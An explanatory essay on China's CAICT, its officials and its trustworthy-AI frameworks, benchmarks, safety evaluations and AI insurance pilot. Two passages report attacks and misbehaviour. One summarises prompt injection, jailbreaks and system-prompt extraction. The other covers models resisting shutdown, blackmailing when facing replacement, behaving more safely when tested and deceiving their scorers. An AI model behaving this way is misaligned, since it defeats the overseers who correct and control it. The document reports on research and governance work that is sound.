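# He Baohong, Wei Kai, Yu Xiaohui and the trustworthy AI work at CAICT

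## CAICT and the posts these officials hold

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a Chinese state research institute that works on telecommunications, the internet and artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees it. CAICT advises the ministry, drafts technical standards with companies, and tests and rates their products. It also houses the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body through which Chinese AI firms have made voluntary safety pledges.

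Three officials stand out in its AI work. He Baohong, now CAICT's chief engineer, used to lead its Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute. Wei Kai directs its Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Yu Xiaohui was president of the whole academy until September 2026, when the Chinese government made him a vice minister at MIIT. (Chinese names put the surname first, so "He" is a surname here.)

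Their posts matter more than posts usually do because most of what CAICT publishes, including the forewords, presents the institution's views. A line in a CAICT report is therefore weak evidence of what He, Wei or Yu personally thinks, though it is good evidence of what a unit produced while one of them ran it. Even that loose link between a document and a person depends on knowing who held which office and when, and some of those dates are hard to establish.

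### What CAICT does

Much of CAICT's output has nothing to do with AI safety, as shown by *中国信通院*, a running list of stories about the academy on the technology news site DoNews. CAICT counts the mobile phones shipped in China each month (21.856 million in September 2026, down 21.7% from a year earlier). It estimated the country's "wireless economy" at 7.9 trillion yuan for 2024, or 5.9% of GDP. In January 2022 it set up a centre on carbon neutrality.

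The list also shows that CAICT was already established in testing before the current wave of AI. In 2022 the French operator Orange authorised one CAICT laboratory to run 5G antenna tests, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, recognised another as a test laboratory for ITU standards. In March 2023 CAICT announced that it would build benchmarks for "large models", the usual Chinese term for large general-purpose AI models such as language models. It said it was doing so because the mainstream datasets and benchmarks were mostly in English.

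*推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声* (Zhu, 2026) gives a clear example, from optical networks, of how the academy works with the ministry. The ITU has a standards strategy for these networks called ION-2030, and China wanted a national group to work on it. CAICT led the preparations under the guidance of an MIIT department. The group was ready to launch at a Beijing trade exhibition in late September 2026, with the main state telecoms operators, Huawei and ZTE among its core members. It aims to get these companies to agree on a single technical route and then to increase China's influence over international standards.

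CAICT convenes organisations in the same way for AI. On 26 March 2026 China published its first industry standard for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. CAICT drafted it with more than 40 other organisations, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security. The standard sets out a common framework of benchmark tests, so drafting it was nearly the same job as designing the tests.

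On 21 April 2026 CAICT opened a first round of evaluations for "trustworthy skills", according to a later issue of the engineering centre's bulletin, *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A skill here is a standard module that packages interfaces, tools, data or services for use by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering. Developers had found that some skills executed tasks wrongly, cost too much, had unclear boundaries or opened security holes. The evaluation has 15 indicators, divided into more than 70 items, which cover whether a skill executes reliably, whether its scheduling stays under control and whether it complies with the rules.

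### The vocabulary

CAICT uses the term "Trustworthy AI" (可信AI) both for a set of properties that an AI system ought to have and for the evaluations that the academy runs under that name. A company that has passed a Trustworthy AI evaluation has met the criteria of one test, which may cover only some of those properties.

A second word, 安全 (*anquan*), causes more trouble in translation because it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack. Translators choose one or use both. AIIA's committee on the subject appears in English as the "Security&Safety Governance Committee". "Safety" also translates 安全 in the names of the AI Safety Benchmark, the recurring tests of AI models and products that CAICT began in April 2024, and the Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledges that AIIA published in December 2024 and extended in July 2025. Readers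 who take "safety" in either name to mean only the prevention of accidents will misunderstand what the tests and pledges cover.

### How one body can advise, draft and test

This arrangement may seem odd to readers used to regulators, standards bodies and test laboratories being separate. Part of the explanation is that, formally, CAICT is a research institute and the government makes the decisions. Under China's Standardization Law, the responsible ministry issues industry standards, so CAICT can write the text of a standard but can't give it final approval.

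The rest of the explanation is practical and has to be inferred. All three jobs draw on the same engineers and company contacts. An engineer who has tested many products knows what a workable standard would require, and after drafting the standard can explain it to a ministry. CAICT's staff move between these roles in public. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行*, filmed Wu Tongning, a deputy director of the AI institute, at an industry conference in October 2026. Wu was there to explain a policy campaign to cultivate companies that provide AI applications, and also took questions on China's AI standards.

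The drawback is that CAICT evaluates companies against criteria that companies helped it write, and its officials also meet those companies as partners. In September 2026 Wei Kai led a delegation to AsiaInfo Security, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, to discuss industry trends, the firm's AI capabilities and safety governance. According to the firm's account, carried in Yicai's *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), the two sides reached broad agreement on further cooperation. Nothing suggests that the visit influenced any rating, and an evaluator that never spoke to developers would probably write bad tests. Still, anyone relying on a CAICT rating should want to know who wrote the criteria and how many products failed.

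CAICT runs AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT staff hold posts in the alliance. MWC Shanghai's June 2025 conference profile, *Kai Wei*, lists Wei as head of both the AI institute and AIIA's "Overall Group". Wang Yuntao gave a presentation on China's AI policies under the names of both organisations, with a CAICT e-mail address. The slides, *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, interpret key government policies, then cover "our work" and introduce AIIA. The Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges by companies rather than regulation, but they are not a purely private initiative, because AIIA, which published them, has its secretariat inside a ministry's research institute.

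### Yu Xiaohui: from the academy to the ministry

Yu's change of post is the best documented of the three. On 20 September 2026 *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, announced that the State Council, China's cabinet, had named him vice minister of industry and information technology. He was still CAICT's president eight weeks earlier, when Liu and Dan (2026) gave him that title in their 24 July report, *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势*. They reported that he presented a collection of digital and AI projects from the Asia-Pacific region at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting that MIIT hosted in Chengdu.

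Before his appointment as vice minister of industry and information technology, Yu Xiaohui was president of CAICT and deputy secretary of its Party committee, according to the two-line official biography in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026). The biography gives no dates for his presidency. It lists him as holding a senior engineering rank and sitting on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body. An older profile, ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, describes him as chief engineer of "CATR of MIIT", with more than 23 years in telecoms research. CATR, the China Academy of Telecommunication Research, was CAICT's earlier name, so Yu rose within the same institution. At that time he worked on broadband plans, the mobile internet and smart cities, and led the Chinese technical experts in a programme of cooperation with the European Union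 on green cities.

Within days of his appointment, he gave the opening speech as vice minister at the exhibition where CAICT's optical-network group was launching. On 26 November he addressed a national meeting on telecoms regulation in Hefei. MIIT's account of the meeting, *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026), gives his titles as vice minister and member of the ministry's leading Party group. He was now instructing institutes like the one from which he had recently advised the ministry. The audience included the heads of provincial telecoms regulators and of "relevant" units under the ministry. CAICT belongs to this category, but the account does not list the units.

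It is not clear who now heads CAICT. The State Council's notice lists several appointments and dismissals but does not mention the academy's presidency, and the newspaper biography names no successor. Searches of the Chinese press up to early December 2026 also found no name. The academy may have an acting head, or a new president may have been appointed internally without publicity.

### He Baohong, Wei Kai and the two institutes

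He Baohong was CAICT's chief engineer by 12 September 2026, when he spoke at a national conference on computing power about what data centres each region should build and how to cut their energy use. Yicai's *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系，推动算力建设由规模扩张转向质效提升* (2026) gives his title but not the date he received it, so one can safely conclude only that he had moved up from the cloud institute by then. Readers can use the title printed with a statement of his to help date it.

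The institute he used to lead covers much besides AI. Li Wei, whom MWC Shanghai lists as *Wei Li*, is one of its deputy directors and is responsible for areas including cloud computing, open-source software, digital transformation and computing services. Li also leads a working group on cloud standards at the China Communications Standards Association, chairs another committee there, and has written more than 50 international and industry standards. The institute and the standards body overlap in the same way on the AI side.

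CAICT's work on trustworthy AI developed in its cloud institute, and the academy's 2021 white paper on the subject dates from that period. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute later took over the evaluation of AI models. The dates of that transfer and of the new institute's founding are uncertain, and the March 2023 announcement of benchmark work doesn't help establish them because it came from CAICT as a whole. Wei Kai was director of the AI institute by June 2025, according to the conference profile, and still held the post in September 2026. Neither the profile nor the September report describes his earlier career, so the natural guess that he came from He's institute is unconfirmed.

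For this reason it is safer to credit the early evaluations to CAICT than to Wei. The institute he now directs handles large-model testing, but that does not mean he was responsible for every test before June 2025.

### The colleagues who speak for the work

Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, is the most senior of these colleagues to have spoken for the work. Wu Tongning, the deputy director who explained the policy campaign, ranks directly below Wei in the AI institute and speaks on standards. Wang Yuntao has presented the work to an international audience, although the slides list only the two affiliations, with no date or job title.

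Among these officials, Hu Naying works most closely on safety. AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu* lists Hu as a "Senior Business Executive" in the AI institute's Department of Safety and Governance. Hu also heads the governance group on AIIA's Security & Safety Governance Committee, and so works on safety for both the institute that tests the models and the alliance whose members build them.

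## He Baohong's institute and the meaning of trustworthy AI

In China, the idea of trustworthy AI predates CAICT's work on it. Science and Technology Daily's *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (2026) credits the idea to He Jifeng (not to be confused with He Baohong), a computer scientist at East China Normal University who proposed it in 2017. While its cloud institute was still responsible for this work, CAICT contributed by breaking the idea into properties that companies could build towards and testers could check.

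### The 2021 white paper

CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research institute of the e-commerce company JD.com, released their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The preface quotes Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China had to ensure the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI. It also cites the AI principles that the G20 proposed in 2019. CAICT and JD thought industry urgently needed to turn such principles into technologies and products. He Wei's *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021), a China Daily report on the conference, lists risks they had in mind, including insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions derived from data.

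The table lists the framework's five properties and examples of the measures under each, taken from an English version of the framework chart in Wang Yuntao's *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023). The chart lists supporting technologies separately, and the table's last column matches them to the properties they serve.

| Property | Examples of measures | Supporting technology |
|---|---|---|
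| Reliable and controllable | A design that lets a human take over; security and robustness tests; protection against attacks on the model | Stability |
| Transparent and explainable | Reproducibility tests; explanations of what the system does and intends; a label showing that AI is in use | Interpretability |
| Data protection | Data risk assessment; reviews of how the company collects, uses and stores data | Privacy protection, including federated learning and differential privacy |
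| Clear responsibilities | System logs; records of training; traceability tests; a way of compensating users | None |
| Diversity and inclusion | Broad data samples; fairness tests; feedback channels | Fairness |

Some of these are much easier to check than others. A tester can disturb a system's inputs and count the errors, or confirm that a log exists. But whether a company would compensate someone its system had harmed depends on law and contracts, which may be why responsibility has no technology of its own.

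Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. Suppose ten hospitals want to train a model to read scans but aren't allowed to share patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the changes to the model's numerical settings. The server averages the changes and sends the updated model back for another round. The records never leave the hospitals, although the changes can still reveal something about them.

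Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result computed on many people's data, usually by adding random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any result is almost equally likely with or without that person's record. In an old survey method that works this way, each respondent privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" three times in four, and people whose true answer is no say it one time in four. A single "yes" is weak evidence of a person's true answer, because it is only three times as likely from someone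 whose true answer is yes (ε is about 1.1). The surveyor can still estimate the true share across a large group. If 40% say "yes", the true share is about 30%.

ε appeals to a body like CAICT because it is a number a tester can ask for. Fairness has no equivalent, since it has several competing mathematical definitions and a system can satisfy one while failing another. The two privacy techniques mainly make it harder to extract people's data, although the summary published with the English translation presents them as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. A face recognition system trained with both could still mistake an attacker in patterned glasses for someone else.

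The white paper's advice to policymakers was to draft more legislation on trustworthy AI, develop commercial insurance for AI, and approach research on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) with caution. Insurance fits a framework built on testing, because no test removes all the risk. According to the news outlet The Paper, CAICT vice president Ao Li similarly argued in October 2026 that protection can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level but not to zero. The caution about general intelligence also fits, though this connection is an inference. Testers check a product against its intended use, and a fully general system would have no single intended use.

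Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the think tank MacroPolo, saw little in this framework that was distinctly Chinese. In MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), he found that the five properties matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and came close to the OECD's definition. The white paper also surveys dozens of foreign initiatives, from White House executive orders to projects at IBM. Sheehan took this as a sign that debates abroad reach Chinese policymakers even when direct American criticism does not.

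Sheehan saw most promise in the testing, which CAICT had begun three months before the white paper. The ImageNet contest had measured and encouraged progress in computer vision, and Sheehan hoped that benchmarks for robustness or explainability could do the same. The comparison works better for robustness, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an explanation is good, whereas ImageNet had an agreed label for every picture that anyone could use to mark the answers. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude for a similar reason.

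### Wang Yuntao at UNCTAD

The following year, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) made trustworthiness and safety one of its three themes, alongside innovation and engineering. Wang Yuntao made the frankest case for the practical approach in slides dated 29 March 2023 for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

Wang began with failures such as Tesla accidents and a breached face recognition system, then cited a compendium of 84 AI ethics documents that showed organisations converging on transparency, security, fairness, accountability and privacy. On the next slide, Wang called "empty talk" of trustworthy AI insufficient and gave three reasons. It is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. Some scholars accuse companies of shelving their principles and publishing ethics statements as "moral whitewashing". And some face recognition apps photograph the user's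 whole body without notice, so experts had warned people to get dressed before using them.

The point about programmers explains much of CAICT's method. An engineer told to make a system fair has no specification to work from, whereas comparing error rates across age groups is a defined task whose result someone else can check. Someone still has to make the ethical decisions about which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Under CAICT's arrangements, a standards committee that includes companies often makes them.

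Wang then applied the framework to two kinds of product. For deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, audio or images), the company providing the algorithm should add a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that lets regulators trace the source. It should also filter private and undesirable material out of its training data before launch. Platforms should label synthetic videos and look for unlabelled ones. These duties are clear, and a tester could check most of them.

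The other example was the "information cocoon", in which a recommendation algorithm shows people more and more of what they already like. Wang proposed a button for rejecting recommendations, and models that learn from what users reject as well as from what they click. Because rejections are rare, the models would also count items that a user saw and ignored. Another measure would recommend goods just before holidays or when particular fruit and vegetables come to market. A company could adopt several of the measures simply to sell more, which fits the source listed in the slides for this part, "corporate research".

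### Adapting the framework to large models

In December 2023, the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, published *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a report on making large models trustworthy. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed. China's internet regulator had issued its first rules for generative AI that July.

SenseTime and the institute set six goals: reliability, robustness, safety/security, fairness, accountability and explainability. Most of the 2021 properties remain in some form, with "reliable and controllable" now split into several parts. Data protection is no longer a separate goal, but it appears in a second scheme, which sorts risks by whether they arise in the software framework used to build the model, the data, the model itself or what it generates.

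That second scheme is more useful because it links each risk to the people who can fix it. Risks in the software layer are ordinary computer security problems. In September 2020, for instance, researchers disclosed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them critical, in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. The usual remedies apply, such as regular scanning, access control and encryption of the model's files.

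For data, SenseTime and the institute recommend vetting sources and screening for "poisoned" examples that an attacker has planted. They also describe a sandbox for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The data's owner encrypts and uploads it, and the training runs inside the sandbox, so neither side has to hand over its data or its original model. Federated learning had served a similar purpose in the 2021 framework, but it suited several parties training one model together. By 2023 the typical case was a bank or hospital adapting somebody else's model.

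The model layer has the most new material. Prompt injection means attacking a model through the text it receives. An attacker can hijack the task, extract the developer's hidden instructions, or "jailbreak" the model by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. The attack can also come indirectly, through a web page or file the model reads. In generated content, the main worry is hallucination, which the report divides into answers that conflict with the user's question, the model's own earlier text, or the facts. Factual errors do the most harm. A model might invent a drug dose, and a patient without medical training would have no reason to doubt it.

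In 2021, testing was mainly a check on a system, but SenseTime and the institute later describe developers using test results to retrain the model. They do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it makes the tests less informative afterwards, because a model trained on a test's results will tend to do better on that test whether or not it has become safer elsewhere.

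In the report, SenseTime and the institute also acknowledge that hidden watermarks, which can record the user, the service and the time, may become unreadable after someone crops or edits the content. The quality of human feedback depends on the people giving it, and a model may learn to deceive the system that scores it and so appear aligned with human values. They therefore call for automated oversight that can keep up with more capable models. They also concede that scientific tools for testing large models are lacking.

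The report is less trustworthy on the companies' own products. The main text uses SenseTime's internal ethics review as its model example, and an appendix of case studies from four of the contributing firms opens with the company's SenseTrust software. In that appendix SenseTime, which helped write the report, claims that its deepfake detector is more than 99% accurate on mainstream datasets and outperforms rival products by over 20% on newer techniques.

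### He Baohong's own statements

None of these texts can be taken as He Baohong's own opinions. The 2023 report names contributing organisations rather than individual authors, and Wang's slides name only Wang. A brief web and news search found no talks, interviews or articles in which He Baohong personally discusses trustworthy AI or large models, though someone who led a large institute probably spoke about its work at Chinese industry events.

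He's September 2026 speech at the China Computing Power Conference was about computing infrastructure. According to Securities Times, He wanted regions with strong computing industries to improve their existing capacity, and resource-rich regions to take on work that does not need an instant response, such as training models. He wanted new AI data centres to install storage and networks along with their processors. He also called for better rules on pricing, trading and compliance in the computing power market, but the speech is no guide to what he thinks makes a model trustworthy.

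### The January 2026 report

CAICT returned to the 2021 white paper in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, its January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The foreword lists the white paper first among four earlier publications on which the report builds. No official signed the foreword, so it represents CAICT as a whole.

The report organises its advice under a framework called "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and application of AI. The 2021 chart already included much of this, since it covered company management as well as engineering and followed a system from planning through testing to operation. But the five properties are no longer used as headings. The new framework sets out what each kind of company should do at each stage, and "safety" has replaced "trustworthy" in the title.

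The change makes sense because many companies now build on models that others have trained. CAICT points out that these companies often know little about the model's data or internal settings. They can add a knowledge base or a filter afterwards, but they cannot repair the model. A framework divided by stage gives them their own list of duties. The drawback is that a company could complete the list without asking whether its system was fair.

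The earlier properties remain as specific checks. In one example from energy companies, an AI system that schedules work in a mine must output its confidence level and the factors behind its decision. A separate set of safety rules then checks the decision before anyone acts on it. The example applies the 2021 demand for explainability to a case where a wrong instruction could cause an accident.

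CAICT's additions mostly concern AI that takes actions, including agents and the ways attackers can exploit the tools they use. They also cover models that resist control. CAICT cites experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. It also cites a blackmail rate of 84% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 when the model faced shutdown, but doesn't mention that Anthropic had built a fictional scenario that gave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. The result shows that the model could behave this way under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

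To catch such behaviour, the report recommends "honeypot" tests disguised as routine tasks, and monitoring a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The 2021 tests were based on the assumption that a system would behave the same way whether or not it was being tested, but CAICT now cites research in which capable models behaved more safely when tested.

CAICT is also blunter about measurement than it was in 2021. It calls current methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, and considers hallucination and bias hard to measure in a standard way. The same report says that in tests by CAICT's AI institute, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30%. If hallucination is hard to measure in a standard way, these percentages describe performance on one set of questions and may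 not carry over to a hospital or a bank.

The report's closing pages are cautious about artificial general intelligence, as the white paper was. CAICT considers AI that might surpass human intelligence or even become self-aware, and finds great uncertainty about whether its behaviour would stay consistent with core human interests. It recommends research into building safety in from the start, along with more flexible governance and international cooperation, but does not recommend slowing AI research. The report describes the October 2025 public statement on superintelligence as a warning about enormous potential risks, and omits the statement's demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

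## Wei Kai's institute and the testing of large models

Wei Kai directs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which tests and grades models. In January 2025, for example, it opened an evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. Most of what outsiders know about this evaluation comes from SenseTime's *A First in China*, which announced that the company's own model had received the top grade.

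### One evaluation from start to finish

A company starts by registering. SenseTime doesn't describe this step, but it probably resembled registration for CAICT's 2026 safety tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes that process in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT publicly invited Chinese companies to register their models. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

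The requirements come from a standard. More than 60 organisations jointly wrote one for multimodal models, *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*. The institute then tests each model on more than 30 indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing. A comprehension test might ask a question about a chart, and a generation test might ask for a picture that matches a description.

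Finally, CAICT grades the model. SenseTime's SenseNova was the first model in China to receive Level 4+, the highest grade. The company reported that the model did well at combining different media and converting between them, was easy to use, and suited many industries. It gave no scores or pass marks and did not say how many other models had entered, so readers can't tell whether SenseNova beat strong rivals or was simply tested before them.

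The grade is also weaker evidence of safety than its name implies. The evaluation belongs to the Trustworthy AI series, but nearly everything SenseTime lists is an ability. None of it corresponds to fairness, data protection or clear responsibilities, which were all in the 2021 white paper's framework. The specialised module may include safety tests, but SenseTime doesn't describe its contents.

The announcement also leaves unclear which version of SenseNova CAICT graded. SenseTime launched the unified model in January 2025 and an updated version, V6, in April, and the announcement describes V6's new features right after the grade.

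### From capability benchmarks to safety tests

CAICT began its benchmark work on large models in March 2023 to make up for the shortage of tests in Chinese. Its general benchmark is now called FactTesting (方升) and has reached version 3.0, according to its report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). CAICT has also produced what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking large models.

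FactTesting covers foreign models as well as Chinese ones. CAICT found that by December 2025 the overall ability of leading language models had risen 30% in a year. Chinese models roughly matched foreign ones on basic abilities but were clearly behind in reasoning. Across all the systems it tested, planning was improving quickly from a low level, while learning without human help remained weak. CAICT wants these results to guide industrial policy, which helps explain why an institute under a ministry tests American models such as GPT-5.2 that don't need its certificate.

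The AI Safety Benchmark followed in April 2024. CAICT built it with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities, and runs it through AIIA. It has over a million test items covering more than 30 types of safety problem under three headings: red lines that models must not cross, social ethics and data security. Some items are plain questions, and others use one of more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, to try to get round the model's safeguards.

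In 2025 CAICT reorganised the framework around five dimensions: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. It also added assessments of particular uses, which assign a risk level based on how often a model hallucinates and what harm would follow. This is an improvement on a single error rate, because an invented tax rule that could get a company fined is more serious than an invented opening time that wastes someone's afternoon.

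The 2026 round groups its tests into five categories, mainly by the kind of product or use. The table gives one example that Ding picked out from each.

| Category of safety/security | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal to AI | Coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI smartphones |
| AI-empowered capabilities | Agent safety/security automation |
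| AI infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

The programme now covers more than models, which makes sense because a phone can leak its owner's messages even if its model would pass every test. The coding autonomy test is harder to interpret because a high score could count as an achievement or as a warning, and CAICT gave few details in its announcement.

In January 2026, almost two years after the safety tests began, CAICT still listed the method for large-model safety benchmarks as a planned standards project. Some delay is reasonable, but the multimodal evaluation was already based on a jointly written standard, while the early safety grades had no comparable industry standard.

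### The 2025 results

The most detailed published results are for coding models. In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, the mildest grade, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk, the worst grade.

CAICT's test set for coding models has more than 15,000 items. To make them, its engineers took code from real open-source projects, created risky examples from it and used attack methods to write malicious instructions. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods.

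The test is large overall but has few items for any particular weakness. Nine languages, 14 functions and 13 attacks make 1,638 combinations, so an even spread would put about nine items in each. With nine items, a single different answer changes the failure rate by 11 percentage points. The results can therefore support a broad grade, but not a reliable finding that a model is weak against one attack in one language.

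CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. In 6% of cases this reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. A filter that checked only the final answers could miss this material.

CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when attackers tried to induce it. Ding's summary doesn't name the model or give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would be very different problems.

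Ding found CAICT's tests intriguing but noted that most of the reported results were anonymous. Anonymity protects companies from embarrassment and may persuade more of them to take part, but it also makes the results much less useful to a hospital or bank choosing a model.

### Wei Kai and what benchmarks should measure

A web and news search found no talk, interview or article in which Wei Kai gives views on agents, safety or what benchmarks should measure. Yicai's report on Wei's September 2026 visit to AsiaInfo Security lists the topics discussed but attributes no remarks to Wei. Wei has probably spoken on these subjects at industry events, but without a record of those remarks, Wei's views can't be compared with the institute's practice.

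CAICT has been quite open about the weaknesses of model testing. In its industry report, it complains that most tests still work like school exams and that research on testing models in changing, realistic conditions has only just begun. Good test data is expensive because people must check even the items that software generates. Using one model to mark another's answers saves labour, but the marking model has its own biases. Popular tests of general knowledge or competition mathematics reveal little about how a model performs in practical work.

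The report also admits that some developers cheat on leaderboards, and that methods for detecting whether a model was trained on the test questions are immature. This is a particular problem for the AI Safety Benchmark because companies helped build it. If a partner can see the test questions, it could train a model on them. CAICT's reports don't explain who has access to the questions, so outsiders can't judge how serious this risk is.

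In its January 2026 safety governance report, CAICT says that the industry has no authoritative, unified set of safety tests and that results from different organisations are hard to compare. It also finds that specialised tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine cover too few situations. A reader could fairly apply these criticisms to the AI Safety Benchmark, although CAICT makes them about the industry as a whole.

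### Independence

The objection that CAICT lacks independence applies to its reports and tests as well as to the standards it writes with companies. The safety governance report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and help, and most of the models in the July 2025 coding test were Alibaba's.

A more recent example comes from *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026), an article on Rizhao News that reads like a company announcement. On 8 July 2026 CAICT and the Internet Society of China held a forum in Beijing on agents. Unisound, a Chinese AI company, learned there that its agent had passed CAICT's first safety assessment of agents that can work across a company's software. At the same forum Unisound became a founding member of an open-source agent community that CAICT had helped to start. This shows that CAICT can have other ties to a company it assesses, though it doesn't suggest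 that membership influenced the result.

The coding results are the best evidence that these relationships haven't made CAICT uniformly lenient. CAICT published totals showing that 11 of the 15 models received a medium or high risk grade. Nine of the 15 came from Alibaba, a major partner, and six from other companies, so at least five of the 11 must have been Alibaba's.

The bigger problem is uneven publicity. Companies announce their good grades, as SenseTime and Unisound did, while CAICT leaves most of the bad results anonymous. Even if every grade is honest, the public mostly sees successes. CAICT could fix much of this without changing its tests by publishing the number of entrants and failures in each round. Naming the products that failed would be even better, though some companies would then stop registering.

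CAICT takes almost the opposite view of company involvement. In the safety governance report, it argues that nobody can assess large models properly without the industry, and that companies currently contribute too little. This argument has some merit, since evaluators need companies to submit their models, at least when those models aren't public.

Ding's 2025 review of three Chinese safety evaluations supports part of CAICT's case. He called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates" and gave its work with AIIA as one reason. But he was praising how regularly CAICT publishes, and regular tests can still be biased. Ding later corrected his conclusion that the benchmark was narrowing and focusing heavily on hallucinations, which he had reached because he missed the coding assessments. Since a specialist who follows this work overlooked a whole set of tests, CAICT should probably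 publish its results in one place.

A second evaluator would help, and MIIT may be creating one. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* describes a plan by the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is also under the ministry. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs, and invited companies and experts to help build a new benchmark. If the centre and CAICT tested the same models, differences between their results could expose mistakes. But the new benchmark would be under the same ministry and would also rely on companies, so it would be a better check on CAICT's methods than on its independence.

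### Version drift and the insurance pilot

Some of the strongest criticism of one-off testing has come from inside CAICT. Vice president Ao Li spoke about AI risk and insurance at the Financial Street Forum in Beijing on 20 October 2026. According to Phoenix's report of the speech, *信通院副院长敖立：AI风险正从“说错话”向“做错事”转变，已造成实质经济损失* (2026), Ao made four observations:

- AI's risks are moving from saying the wrong thing to doing the wrong thing, and have begun to cause real economic losses.
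- Companies increasingly depend on the same few base models, so one flaw could cause harm in many industries and places at once.
- Models' behaviour drifts quickly from version to version, so an assessment at a single moment can't vouch for long-term performance or safety.
- General benchmarks and fragmented data can't directly support insurance pricing.

The Paper reported the same four points.

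Drift is a serious problem for any certificate. If CAICT tests an agent in June and the developer replaces the underlying model in August, the certificate no longer describes the product customers are using. It is easy to be confused about which version was certified. Readers of SenseTime's announcement, for example, can't tell which version of SenseNova earned Level 4+.

General benchmarks also don't supply the error rates and costs that insurers need to set prices. An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the number of incidents it expects multiplied by their average cost. If an agent pays 100,000 invoices a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of 5,000 yuan per error, the expected loss is 10 × 5,000, or 50,000 yuan a year. A benchmark's failure rate can't simply be used as the error rate, because testers choose difficult or hostile cases. A model that fails 5%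 of them might fail far less often in ordinary work.

Shared base models make insurance even harder, because it works best when customers' losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a separate 1% chance of making a claim this year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it harms them all, the expected number is still ten, but the insurer would face no claims in most years and 1,000 at once every hundred years on average.

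CAICT has responded by running a pilot with PICC Property and Casualty, a state-owned insurer. For each risk, CAICT tries to identify what would trigger an incident, how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Since September 2026 the two have taken one company's "digital employee", an agent that does office work, through the whole process from risk assessment to taking out liability insurance. Ao said they had also set up monitoring for the life of the policy and a way to work out the cause of any incident. A separate agreement brings in China Re's property and casualty business, which can help spread large losses. CAICT is saving the assessments to build the data insurers lack.

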